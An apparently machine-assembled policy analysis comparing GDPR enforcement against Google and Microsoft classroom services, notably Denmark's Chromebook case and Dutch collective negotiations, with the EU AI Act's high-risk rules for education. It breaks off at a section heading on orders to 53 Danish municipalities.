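# What data protection enforcement against school technology predicts for compliance with the EU AI Act

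## The two laws and the duties they place on schools and their suppliers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on personal data. It has applied to companies and public bodies since May 2018, and Norway and Iceland also apply it through the European Economic Area. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few AI uses, sets detailed requirements for a list of high-risk uses, and places few or no duties on most other software. Schools come under both laws because pupils' names, essays and login times are personal data, and four of the listed high-risk uses are in education.

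Since 2019, data protection regulators, school authorities and campaigners in several countries have tried to bring Google's and Microsoft's classroom services into line with the GDPR. The AI Act's high-risk rules have no such history. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, sets 2 December 2027 as the date they begin to apply to education, with a later date for some systems already in use. Predictions of how schools and their suppliers will behave under the AI Act therefore rely on how they have behaved under the GDPR. How accurate those predictions are will depend partly on how similar the two laws are.

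### The GDPR: controllers, processors and the regulator

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) assigns responsibility according to who decides why and how to process personal data. The body that decides is the controller. For classroom software, that is usually the school, the municipality that runs it, or a ministry. A processor handles personal data on the controller's behalf and only on its instructions. A typical example is a cloud company that stores a school's documents and email. If that company hires another firm to run a data centre or support desk, that firm is a sub-processor, and the controller must authorise its use.

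Article 28 requires a contract between the controller and the processor. The processor must promise to follow documented instructions, keep the data secure, help meet the controller's obligations, delete or return the data at the end, and submit to audits. A processor that begins to decide purposes for itself becomes a controller for that part of the processing. This rule is important in schools because a cloud service holds the documents and messages people write and also generates diagnostic data (called Service Data in Google's contracts), which records how each person uses the service. A supplier that uses diagnostic data to improve its own products will find it hard to argue that it is only following a school's instructions.

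Most GDPR obligations fall on the controller, which must have a legal basis for the processing, inform the people concerned and be able to prove that it complies. As controller, a small municipality can be responsible for how a multinational's software processes its pupils' data.

The controller must also write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before some kinds of processing. *Article 35 Data protection impact assessment* requires one when processing, particularly with new technologies, is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people affected, and set out measures to address them. One DPIA may cover a set of similar operations, so a municipality does not have to write a new one for each of its schools.

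If the DPIA shows that a high risk would remain, the controller must consult the data protection authority, the national regulator that enforces the GDPR, before the processing begins. An authority that expects an infringement has up to eight weeks to reply with written advice, as the nearly identical British text in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 36 GDPR Prior consultation* sets out. It can add six weeks in complex cases. A controller need not consult if its own DPIA concludes that the risks are under control, so the authority's early involvement depends on how candidly and competently the controller assesses them.

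Article 58 gives the authority powers to investigate, such as demanding information and carrying out audits, and powers to correct. The corrective ones that recur in the school cases are:

- a reprimand, which records an infringement and demands nothing further;
- an order to bring the processing into compliance, which may specify how and by when;
- a temporary or permanent limit on the processing, up to a ban;
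- a fine, on top of these measures or in place of them.

The authority can also warn a controller about processing that the controller has only planned, and suspend transfers of data to countries outside the Union. It can direct these measures at a controller or a processor, but an order to a municipality places no direct obligation on the company that wrote the software.

### What the AI Act counts as high-risk in a school

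Where the GDPR looks at who decides, the AI Act looks first at what a system is for. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the Act as the AI Omnibus left it, includes Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Point 3 of the list covers AI systems intended for four purposes in education and vocational training:

- (a) determining access or admission to institutions, or assigning people to them;
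- (b) evaluating learning outcomes, including when those outcomes steer a person's learning;
- (c) assessing the level of education that a person will receive or be able to access;
- (d) monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and only a further legal act can change it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission reviewed the list in May 2026 and saw no need for immediate changes.

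Ordinary word processing, email, shared folders, video calls and school laptops are therefore not high-risk AI, however much data they collect. Most of the GDPR cases centre on these products, so the cases are evidence about how institutions and suppliers behave, not about high-risk products. They show how a municipality reacts to an order, how a ministry negotiates, and what Google or Microsoft will change and for whom. The main exception is the cases on exam monitoring, since that use is on the high-risk list.

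A classroom suite can contain both high-risk and other software. The Commission's draft would treat several AI components as one system where their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual, but would exclude separable functions from that system. On that reading, a grading module does not make the email program in the same suite high-risk.

The hardest boundary to draw is within point (b). The European Commission counts summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, as high-risk, but not formative evaluation, which helps a student improve along the way. Software that proposes marks for tests counting towards a final grade is therefore high-risk, while pronunciation software and tutoring systems that adjust the difficulty of exercises to the pupil are not. A learning assistant that gives feedback all term is high-risk if the teacher also uses its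 reports to decide final grades.

This is a narrow reading, and the wording of the Act could support a broader one. Point (b) expressly includes evaluation that steers the learning process, which sounds much like adaptive tutoring. The draft also lists adaptive learning resources as a possible result of evaluation, a few paragraphs before it excludes adaptive systems. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and guidelines of this kind do not bind the courts. The Commission has told suppliers of adaptive software that they are probably outside point (b), but their status is less certain than that of exam-grader suppliers.

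The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of worked examples for suppliers and schools, illustrates the other three points. Its high-risk examples include a tool that recommends special-education placements, live monitoring of online exams, and a municipal system that assigns children to schools by home address, siblings and capacity. A plagiarism check on homework is not high-risk, because it does not monitor students during a test. A website that suggests degree courses based on interests the pupil has stated is also not high-risk.

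#### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system may match one of the listed uses and still escape. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider, meaning the company or body that develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name, must show that the system does one of the following:

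- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the year of schooling applied for, or averaging marks a teacher has already given;
- improves the result of completed human work, such as checking a finished exam paper for ambiguous wording;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, such as flagging a teacher's inconsistent grading;
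- prepares for an assessment, such as indexing and translating application files.

According to the Commission's draft, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so adding a person at the end does not take it off the list. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their data to evaluate personal aspects such as performance or behaviour. The Commission expects AI systems used in education to do this often, so the exemption will probably be narrower in schools than the four conditions suggest.

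Its own examples do not always fit that expectation. In one exempted use, a human proctor who already has a suspicion asks a system to analyse a student's keystrokes and mouse movements during an online test and report whether they are consistent with cheating. That seems to be an evaluation of an individual's behaviour, and hence profiling. A supplier could rely on the example in good faith and a supervisor could still disagree.

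The provider makes this decision itself. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database, and hand over the documentation if an authority asks. The AI Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

#### The ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would clearly cover software that infers boredom or anxiety from pupils' faces through a webcam. The Commission interprets "educational institutions" broadly, to include public and private bodies, all ages, and online as well as classroom teaching. No assessment or certificate can make a banned system lawful, and both the company that sells it and the school that uses it break the law.

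### What suppliers and schools must do

The AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer, which is the body that uses the system under its own authority. In education the provider will usually be a software company and the deployer a school, university or municipality. A deployer can become the provider, for instance by changing what a system is for.

The provider carries the longer list. The requirements for the product are in Articles 9 to 15, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints with the changes marked, and the provider's other duties start at Article 16. It must:

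- run a risk management process throughout the system's life, and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18;
- use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias;
- write technical documentation, and build the system so that it logs events automatically;
- give deployers instructions for use that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits;
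- design the system so that people can understand its output, disregard it and stop it;
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- keep a quality management system, assess the product's conformity with all of the above, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the system;
- correct the system if it turns out not to comply.

The deployer's duties concern use. They appear in Articles 26 and 27, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* also reproduces in full. A school or municipality must:

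- follow the instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the supplier and the authority if it seems to present a serious risk;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
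- tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them;
- use the supplier's information when writing its DPIA;
- if it is a public authority, register its use, and refrain from using any high-risk system that the supplier has not registered;
- if it is a public body or provides a public service, complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use.

A school can meet several of these duties only if the supplier has met its own. It cannot oversee a grading system competently if the instructions are vague about where the system makes errors, and it has no means of inspecting the training data.

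For most education systems, nobody outside the supplier checks the product before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 43* states that providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no notified body, the Act's term for an accredited outside assessor. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes the steps. The provider verifies its own quality management system, checks its own technical documentation against the requirements, confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation, and then signs off.

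Biometric systems, which are point 1 of the Act's high-risk list, can require an outside assessor. An exam monitoring product that also identified people remotely by their faces could fall under that point, and its provider would need outside assessment unless it had fully applied recognised technical standards. A tool that only confirms that the person at the keyboard is the registered candidate does not fall under it. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to education.

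A CE mark on a grading tool is the supplier's own statement that the tool complies with the AI Act. Both the AI Act and the GDPR rely on an assessment by an interested party, which a regulator may ask to see afterwards. The school writes the central assessment under the GDPR, whereas the supplier writes most of the assessment under the AI Act.

### One tool under both laws: automated essay grading

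Suppose a company adds a feature to its classroom suite that reads pupils' essays and proposes marks. A municipality turns it on in its secondary schools, and the marks count towards the year's grade. The feature evaluates learning outcomes under point (b), even though teachers can change any mark. If it only commented on draft essays, the high-risk rules would not apply under the Commission's draft, but the GDPR would still apply in the same way.

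The company is the provider and must meet its duties without waiting for a customer to ask. Before offering the feature, it must test whether the marks are accurate, and whether they are equally accurate for groups such as pupils writing in a second language. It must also document the results, explain the limits in the instructions, build in a way for teachers to override a mark, run the internal control procedure and register the system.

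As the deployer, the municipality looks for the feature in the EU database, completes its fundamental rights impact assessment, and names and trains the teachers who will oversee the marking. It also tells pupils that AI helps grade them. If teachers notice that marks are systematically too high or too low for one group, and the fault amounts to a serious risk, the municipality must stop using the feature and report the problem, while the company is responsible for repairing the model.

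Under the GDPR, the same municipality is the controller for the essays and marks, and the company is its processor. The municipality needs a legal basis for having software read and score the pupils' work, and a contract that covers the feature. It also needs a DPIA, because scoring children with a new technology is likely to be high-risk processing. If the company uses the essays to train models for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The AI Omnibus does not change these GDPR rules, so a CE mark does not show whether the data processing is lawful.

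Biased marks would thus raise two separate complaints. A data protection authority would normally begin with the municipality, as controller, and ask why it processed pupils' data unfairly. The market surveillance authority, acting under the AI Act, could go straight to the company and ask how the model passed its tests. The GDPR has no real equivalent of this second route for a supplier that stays within its role as processor, and this is the main reason to be careful when using the school cases to predict compliance with the AI Act.

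The table sets the elements of the GDPR beside their nearest equivalents in the AI Act.

| GDPR | Nearest equivalent in the AI Act | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Controller (school, municipality, ministry) | Deployer | Partial. Usually the same body, but the deployer answers for use and not for the design of the product |
| Processor (cloud company) | Provider | Poor. A processor follows the school's instructions; a provider sets the system's purpose and has extensive duties of its own |
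| Sub-processor | Supplier of a model or component built into the system | Poor. Both need a written agreement, but a component supplier does not act on the school's behalf |
| Contract with the processor (Article 28) | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Poor. The school instructs the processor; the provider instructs the school |
| DPIA (Article 35) | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Fairly good. The deployer may reuse parts of its DPIA |
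| Prior consultation of the regulator (Article 36) | Notifying the authority of the assessment's results | Poor. The AI Act gives the school no deadline for a reply and no right to advice |
| Certification (voluntary) | Conformity assessment and CE mark (compulsory) | Poor. The provider usually assesses itself |
| Informing people about the use of their data | Informing people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them | Fairly good, but the AI Act's duty is narrower |
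| Data protection authority | Market surveillance authority | Partial. It may be a different body, with powers over products |
| Reprimand, order, ban, fine (Article 58) | Corrective action, restriction, withdrawal or recall of the product, fine | Partial. Withdrawal takes a product away from every school in a country, where a GDPR order may reach only one municipality |

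## Four views of what the school cases predict

People who have brought, negotiated or defended the school cases disagree about what the cases mean for the AI Act. Campaigners and parents who complained say that duties placed on schools do not reach the companies that write the software. The Dutch education cooperatives have worked on the principle that suppliers change when buyers act together with a regulator's backing, and the Danish regulator has pushed municipalities in the same direction. Some lawyers point out that the AI Act regulates the makers of products, which would make the GDPR record a poor guide. Google and Microsoft maintain that their products already comply with data protection law.

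Only the lawyers and a few regulators have said much about how authorities will enforce the AI Act. The campaigners, buyers and suppliers were talking about the GDPR, so any forecast for the AI Act has to be inferred from what they said about the school cases.

### Duties on schools do not bind the supplier

The Austrian organisation noyb, which brings privacy complaints against technology companies, has made this argument most fully. noyb's *Microsoft violates children’s privacy* (2024) accompanied two complaints about Microsoft 365 Education, the school version of Microsoft's office suite. Because Microsoft treats the school as the controller, the school must answer pupils' requests for their data and, in theory, audit Microsoft. In practice Microsoft holds the data and writes the terms, which a school can only accept or reject. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, said of schools auditing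 Microsoft: "Everyone knows that such contractual arrangements are out of touch with reality."

The Austrian education ministry had the same trouble as schools, so schools' small size and need for more help do not fully explain the problem. According to noyb's account of the first Austrian decision, issued in October 2025, the data protection authority stressed that Microsoft had not fully informed the ministry about the processing. In the case behind the second decision, issued in January 2026, noyb (2026) reports that both the school and the ministry said they had not known about the tracking cookies in the software until noyb complained. If a national ministry does not know what a product does, training head teachers will not solve the problem. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, accused big technology companies of "trying to get all the power, but shifting all responsibilities" to their European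 customers.

Jesper Graugaard, the father whose 2019 complaint started the Danish case over Chromebooks (laptops that run Google's software), stresses delay and dependence. In January 2024 the Danish regulator ordered 53 municipalities to stop passing pupils' data to Google without a legal basis, and gave them until August to comply. Graugaard wrote to The Privacy Dad, a parent's blog, that the only result so far was that "those responsible are getting more time to fix the problem" (*Final Decision on Chromebook Case in Denmark*).

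He had explained the delay a few months before in an interview with The Privacy Dad, *Jesper Graugaard's Fight Against Chromebooks in Danish Schools (1/2)*. By his account, an earlier ban in Helsingør, his home municipality, lasted about three months because the schools had no other way to teach. A regulator can hardly enforce an order for long if the pupils it protects would lose their lessons. In the second part, *Jesper Graugaard's Fight Against Chromebooks in Danish Schools (2/2)*, he adds that Denmark depends on two suppliers that can change their conditions at any time without necessarily breaching a contract. He says one such change by Google gave more than eight thousand Helsingør children YouTube profiles showing their full name, school and year group, and that the municipality did not notice until he pointed it out.

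On this reasoning, schools will be slow to meet their duties as deployers under the AI Act and will meet them only on paper. A school will name a teacher to oversee a grading system, but the teacher will know only what the supplier put in the instructions. The school will complete its fundamental rights impact assessment by copying the supplier's text. If it discovers during exam season that the system is biased, it will have nothing to replace it with. This is an inference, since noyb's complaints concern the GDPR and Graugaard's only remark on AI was a complaint that salespeople were touring schools to make them "ready for AI" while his case was undecided.

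noyb's own success limits how far the inference reaches. It complained about Microsoft as well as about the school and the education authorities, and the Austrian regulator issued orders to Microsoft directly. Its experience is therefore evidence that duties placed on schools are weak, and also some evidence that duties placed on the company are not. The AI Act contains both kinds. Someone who accepts everything noyb has argued could still expect the provider's duties to work, provided that an authority enforces them.

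### Organised buyers with a regulator behind them can move suppliers

Dutch schools and universities negotiate with Google and Microsoft collectively through SURF, the IT cooperative for higher education and research, and SIVON, its counterpart for primary and secondary schools. They also commission assessments for their members. The consultancy Privacy Company wrote the data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) that the talks with both companies were based on.

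The best evidence for this approach is the order of events in Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021). A first round of talks with Google dealt with two of the ten high risks in the DPIA. SURF and SIVON then asked the Dutch data protection authority for advice. It advised schools to stop using the product before the next school year unless the problems were solved, and Google agreed to measures on the remaining eight. The buyers and the supplier were the same in both rounds, and the main change was the regulator's deadline. Both sides had a lot to lose, because 52% of Dutch primary schools used Google's service and would have had to switch software over the summer holiday.

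Joint assessment also saves work for both schools and suppliers. The Working Group on Digital Education's *Recent developments in data protection and safeguarding privacy in digital education* (2024), a paper for officials from EU education ministries, explains that a central DPIA covers most of the analysis, so each school only has to assess its own use. The supplier answers one set of questions instead of hundreds. By 2024 Flanders, Norway and Finland had begun or were testing similar schemes.

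Denmark came to joint action later and under more pressure. In autumn 2022 its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, ordered each of the 53 municipalities to get its contract with its processor changed, which a municipality has little power to do alone. In its next order, in January 2024, Datatilsynet noted that Danish law punishes disobedience with a fine or up to six months in prison. It also encouraged joint assessments in that decision, according to the Working Group. That June, Google promised KL, the association of Danish municipalities, to stop collecting and using the pupils' data, as the Danish news service DKNYT's *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning* reported, although some points about the contract remained open.

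Hanne Marie Motzfeldt, a professor of administrative law at the University of Copenhagen, recommended the same course to members of the Danish parliament. In her slides in Folketinget's *Rundbordsdrøftelse om Chromebook-sagen* (2024), she called on public authorities to act before problems arise, adopt codes of conduct and cooperate when dealing with large suppliers. She also warned that suppliers who accumulate data from public bodies gain an advantage over competitors and lock their customers in. Lock-in leaves buyers with much less leverage if they wait until after the purchase to negotiate.

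Datatilsynet takes a similar view of timing. In January 2024 it stated that an organisation must know how a tool processes personal data, and be able to document it, before using the tool. Two years later it issued serious criticism of 51 municipalities. Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*, a lawyer's digest of Danish decisions, reports that Datatilsynet's closing remarks said the municipalities could have avoided the whole affair by making the assessments before buying. The remarks added that a controller that cannot establish what a product does with personal data cannot lawfully buy and use it. If municipalities took that rule literally, a supplier that withheld information would lose the sale.

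The Dutch cooperatives have already used their method on an AI product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Privacy-Web's *SURF raadt gebruik van Microsoft 365 Copilot vooralsnog af vanwege privacyrisico's* reported that SURF advised institutions and school boards against using it for the time being because it considered the high risks insufficiently mitigated. After further talks, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) recorded that Microsoft had taken or announced measures on all four high risks, and the update now rated two of them as medium. SURF still recommended restraint, and institutions had to write policies, change settings and monitor the quality of the output themselves.

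Copilot is a general assistant and is not in itself on the AI Act's high-risk list, but the same DPIA touched on a use that is. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's AI assistant* (2025), SURF saw possible problems if institutions were to use AI in admissions.

The cooperatives' experience suggests that schools could examine a grading system together before buying it, share most of the impact assessment and refuse suppliers whose documentation is inadequate, though the cooperatives have not predicted how the AI Act will work out for schools. The nearest thing to a statement about the Act comes from the Dutch data protection authority, which, according to the Working Group, told institutions to start preparing their policies and teachers without waiting for it.

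The Working Group also lists reasons why the Dutch results may not be repeated in other countries. An agreement with a supplier in one country does not automatically apply in another, even though the GDPR is the same in both, and whether improvements spread depends heavily on the supplier. The Dutch negotiators had less leverage because Google's service had no equivalent alternative. In 2023 the Dutch and Flemish education ministers asked the European Commission to support joint work, so that each country would not have to negotiate alone. Commissioner Věra Jourová replied that the EU already had a strong legal framework, pointed to the role of national regulators, and suggested discussing the matter in the review of the EU's digital education plan, but did not offer a European negotiator.

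### The AI Act regulates the maker, so the record is a poor guide

The AI Act binds the maker of a high-risk system before sale and lets authorities act against the maker directly, whereas a GDPR order to a municipality changes the software only if the supplier agrees. If Google was slow to respond to an order addressed to Helsingør, that is weak evidence of how a company would respond to an order addressed to itself. Unlike Google, a firm that makes only exam monitoring software has no other products to sell while it disputes an order.

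*From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025), a law student's working paper from a joint Stanford and Vienna programme, describes the GDPR as a fundamental rights law and the AI Act as a product safety law, which is the legal distinction behind this argument. Zhou still treats GDPR experience as relevant, because both laws rely heavily on national authorities and the problems this has caused under the GDPR are "likely to echo under the AI Act".

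Zhou's main example is Meta. Just before the GDPR began to apply in 2018, Meta changed its terms of service to justify behavioural advertising as part of its contract with users instead of asking for their consent. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta because its European headquarters are there, accepted this in a draft decision. Other national regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, overruled the Irish regulator. Ireland then fined Meta €390 million. The law applied directly to the supplier throughout, but the case still took more than four years because the regulators disagreed.

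According to Zhou, the AI Act improves on this in two ways. It concentrates resources on the riskier systems, and it gives the Commission's AI Office central control over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. National authorities remain the main enforcers of the high-risk rules, the part of the Act that matters most to schools.

*Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (2023), a law journal article about the draft Act, was more pessimistic. It predicted that the Act's reliance on self-regulation and the technical complexity of enforcement would cause significant difficulties, based on evidence from the most similar parts of the GDPR. This objection applies strongly to education, where providers carry out most conformity assessments themselves. The advantage of regulating providers before sale depends on someone outside the company eventually reading the documentation.

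Some differences between the laws could also make compliance harder. In Bloomberg Government's *Europe’s Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI*, an IBM representative named Leclerc said the comparison with the GDPR does not always fit because "there are so many more actors in the AI chain." A grading tool may involve one company that trains the model, another that builds the marking software, a reseller, and a municipality that adapts the result. The GDPR cases were hard to resolve even though they involved only a school, a ministry and one supplier.

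Regulators tend to treat the GDPR as useful experience. Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, argued in TechTarget's *GDPR, EU AI Act will overlap as businesses face enforcement* that data protection authorities have a head start because many AI systems process personal data and many authorities have already handled such cases. Ireland's regulator similarly called for learning from eight years of GDPR enforcement, according to MLex's *AI Act alignment will require lessons learned from GDPR, Irish regulator says*. Both were speaking for bodies with an interest in the work, but some campaigners agree with them. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, organised a conference panel whose programme entry, CPDP's *Effective Remedies for AI-Induced Harms* (2025), called data protection authorities "strong contenders" to supervise the AI Act and proposed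 to draw lessons from their record.

None of these people claims that the school cases predict nothing. That would be an inference from the structure of the AI Act, and it would apply only to providers' duties. Schools will also have duties as deployers, and their record under the GDPR is the best available evidence of how they will handle them. If past cases are a poor guide, that alone is no reason for optimism, since they would not reliably predict success either.

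### The products already comply

A month after Datatilsynet banned Google's education service in Helsingør in July 2022, Google Cloud's head of privacy set out the company's position in *Helping European education providers navigate privacy assessments* (Crandall, 2022). Crandall argued that only the school, as controller, can complete a DPIA. He said Google can provide information and settings, and that it processes documents and messages in its core services only on the customer's instructions. He also wrote that the regulator had made clear that the underlying reason for the ban was "not a deficiency of privacy, security or GDPR compliance" in the product.

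Microsoft has been just as firm. When the Austrian regulator ordered it to stop using unnecessary cookies, a spokesperson told AFP that the education product "meets all required data protection standards" and that institutions could continue to use it (*Austria orders Microsoft to stop tracking school children*, 2026). The company also takes this position on AI. Kimmijser, a Microsoft manager in the Netherlands, writes in the post *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (2026) that organisations can use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR. Because Copilot's output may be inaccurate, Kimmijser advises users to review it and says organisations are responsible for ensuring that users understand what kind of tool it is.

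The disagreements among German regulators are the best support for the suppliers' complaint that the rules are unclear. In late 2022 the joint conference of German data protection authorities concluded that organisations could not prove that their use of Microsoft 365 was lawful. In *Richtungsweisende Bewertung der Datenschutzkonferenz zu Microsoft 365* (2022), Thuringia's commissioner publicised the finding as a landmark. The law firm Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026) reports that the finding caused considerable uncertainty among users.

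Three years later the authority in Hesse, a member of that conference, reached a different result. Its report on Microsoft 365 (HBDI, 2025) includes recommendations for public bodies and companies in the state, and PPC Land's *German regulator approves Microsoft 365 for GDPR compliance* (2025) summarised it as concluding that organisations can use the product lawfully. *Zwischen Cloud und Kontrolle* (2025), by the practising lawyers Hessel, Ziegler-Kiefer and Schneider, also concluded that lawful use is possible in principle. In another German state, the regulator recommended that schools stop using the product but took no action against those that continued, as IAPP's *German state DPA will not take action against schools for using Microsoft* reported. A head teacher who followed these developments could reasonably doubt whether the law required a change of software.

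Industry groups also argue that the stakes are low. Camilla Ley Valentin, director of the Danish trade association DI Digital, objected that the 2024 order concerned pseudonymised and aggregated usage data, such as whether a button works better in green than in blue, in a statement printed by The Privacy Dad. Her argument is about harm more than compliance. On the legal question, the Working Group holds that the GDPR applies because people remain indirectly identifiable from pseudonymised diagnostic data.

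If the suppliers' account is right, providers under the AI Act would mostly be ready on time, and the failures would be in schools that skip their assessments or ignore the instructions. Disputes would persist because national authorities interpret the same rules differently. This forecast follows from where the two companies place the blame in the GDPR cases, though neither makes it in these statements.

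The companies' own announcements are the main evidence against them. Schoonis and Venables (2023), both Google executives, maintained in *Google Workspace earns Dutch government's stamp of approval* that the services had always supported GDPR compliance. In the same post, they announced new contractual commitments on Service Data and a version of ChromeOS in which Google acts as processor, both results of the Dutch DPIAs. Microsoft likewise presented its changes to Copilot as a response to the concerns of SURF and the Dutch government that would benefit all its commercial customers. Companies may improve products that were already lawful, but a change from controller to processor addresses the regulators' central criticism.

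The German and Danish findings support the same view. Loschelder explains that the 2022 German conclusion rested partly on a lack of transparency about which data Microsoft processed and for what purposes, which schools could not have fixed by keeping better records. Hesse changed its view only after ten months of negotiations that involved Microsoft. Crandall had stressed that the Danish ban affected a single municipality, but orders to 53 municipalities followed within about ten weeks. In 2024 Datatilsynet found that the municipalities had no legal basis for passing on pupils' data for some of Google's own purposes.

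Poor documentation was also a problem for customers with far more legal staff than a school. Slides from the Danish parliament's round table quote a 2024 decision by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. It found that the European Commission's contract for Microsoft 365 did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft would collect and why. The suppliers are right that a good product does not relieve a customer of its own duties, but their claim that the product was never the problem is much weaker.

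### Where the views part

The holders of these views would answer the following questions differently, and evidence can test each answer.

1. Does the software change when a regulator orders a school authority to comply? Graugaard saw mainly extensions of time. Datatilsynet's strategy assumes that many municipalities under the same order can obtain what one cannot, while Google's first account of the Danish ban implied that the software did not need to change.
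2. Can a regulator hold the supplier itself responsible, and does the supplier then obey? noyb's complaints depend on it. A clear yes would also support those who expect more from a law that addresses the maker.
3. Do suppliers change their products for organised buyers, and do schools in other countries get the same terms? The Dutch cooperatives' results show what a national group can achieve, and the Working Group doubts that they spread automatically.
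4. Do schools carry out the assessments that only they can complete? Both the cooperatives and the suppliers rely on schools to do this last part. noyb's argument suggests that they cannot do it properly without information that the supplier holds.
5. Do regulators treat uses on the AI Act's high-risk list more strictly than ordinary classroom software? If they do, cases about email and shared documents will understate how firmly authorities will act on grading and exam monitoring.
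6. Which authorities will supervise AI in schools, and will they use their powers over suppliers? Zhou expects the GDPR's problems with national enforcement to return, whereas Talus sees experienced regulators with a head start.
7. How long does compliance take? Graugaard waited more than four years for the 2024 order. Those who regard the AI Act as product law would expect its duties before sale to shorten the wait, and the dates in the school cases show how much time there is to save.

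## Do orders to schools change the software? Denmark's Chromebook case, 2019 to 2026

Datatilsynet, the Danish regulator, addressed its decisions in the Chromebook case to municipalities and never to Google, so the case is a good test of whether orders to schools can change a supplier's product. Google agreed to stop using Danish pupils' data to develop its own products four and a half years after the first complaint. At that point, more than half of Denmark's 98 municipalities were less than two months from a deadline they could not meet without Google's help.

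### From a YouTube message to a ban

In 2019 a friend of an eight-year-old boy in Helsingør borrowed the boy's school computer and posted a message on YouTube. The boy's name and school were visible there, according to The Local's *Danish municipalities failed to protect kids data on school laptops* (2024). His father, Jesper Graugaard, complained to Datatilsynet on 11 December 2019. The municipality replied that the incident had probably put nobody's rights at risk, so it had not needed to report it. Three weeks later it reported a data breach. Several other municipalities reported similar incidents, and Datatilsynet handled them together.

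At this stage the fault seemed to lie with the schools, and correcting it seemed to require changing only a few administrator settings. Allan Frank, the lawyer and IT security specialist who handled the case at Datatilsynet, said that someone had to configure the laptops manually and that most municipalities had handed them out with the default settings (DK Nyt, *Brug af Chromebooks overtræder GDPR*, 2020). Aalborg, Tårnby and Ballerup had responded by blocking YouTube during school hours.

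Datatilsynet's first decision, on 10 September 2021, widened the case. The regulator expressed "serious criticism", its stronger form of reprimand, of Helsingør and ordered the municipality to assess the risks of Chromebooks and Google's classroom suite, Workspace for Education, based on where the data actually went. If the risks were high, Helsingør also had to write a DPIA, and any processing that still carried a high risk at the deadline had to stop.

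Helsingør delivered its assessment two months later. Datatilsynet's *Datenschutzbehörde lässt Verarbeitungsverbot im Fall Chromebook fallen* (2022), a German translation of the next decision, quotes it at length. The municipality argued that it needed no DPIA because it had switched off Google's additional services, such as YouTube. It rated the likelihood that Google would use the data for its own purposes as low, citing the contract and letters from Google, but added that it could not completely rule out a breach of contract. It also calculated that the chance of an American authority obtaining the data in breach of EU law would reach only 50% even if it added fifty years to its five-year assessment period.

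Datatilsynet was not persuaded, and on 14 July 2022 it banned Helsingør from processing personal data with Chromebooks and Workspace until the municipality had properly documented its use and brought it into line with the GDPR. It also suspended transfers of data to the United States. Both measures took effect immediately, and Helsingør had until 3 August to close accounts and delete data already transferred. EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022), an English summary, gives two main reasons. The municipality had not assessed the risks of this particular arrangement with Google in light of what a public authority may do with data, and the contract let support staff outside the EU see the data without the required protection.

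Frank praised the municipality's mapping of its data as "great and skilled work". According to DK Nyt's *Datatilsynet forbud mod Chromebooks gælder kun i Helsingør*, he also told the press that Google's contractual promise not to use school data was insufficient, at least once the municipality itself had cast doubt on it. Helsingør's candour therefore counted against it, which gives the next municipality a reason to be less candid. The same problem will arise with any law that relies on written self-assessment.

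Google treated the ban as a matter for its customer. Two of its vice presidents, Brittan and Solomon, wrote in *Providing our EU Education customers’ with data transfer protections* that "the ruling does not apply to Google directly". They listed certificates, encryption options and setup guides that might help, but did not offer to change what Google did with the data.

On 18 August Datatilsynet upheld the ban. It said that the Danish law on public schools allows municipalities to process pupils' data to teach them, but not to hand the data to another controller for purposes such as developing a technology supplier's applications. This point would decide the case eighteen months later. According to the compliance firm ComplyCloud, the regulator also found that Helsingør's contract did not protect the data that Google could derive from pupils' use of the service.

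### Four orders to 53 municipalities

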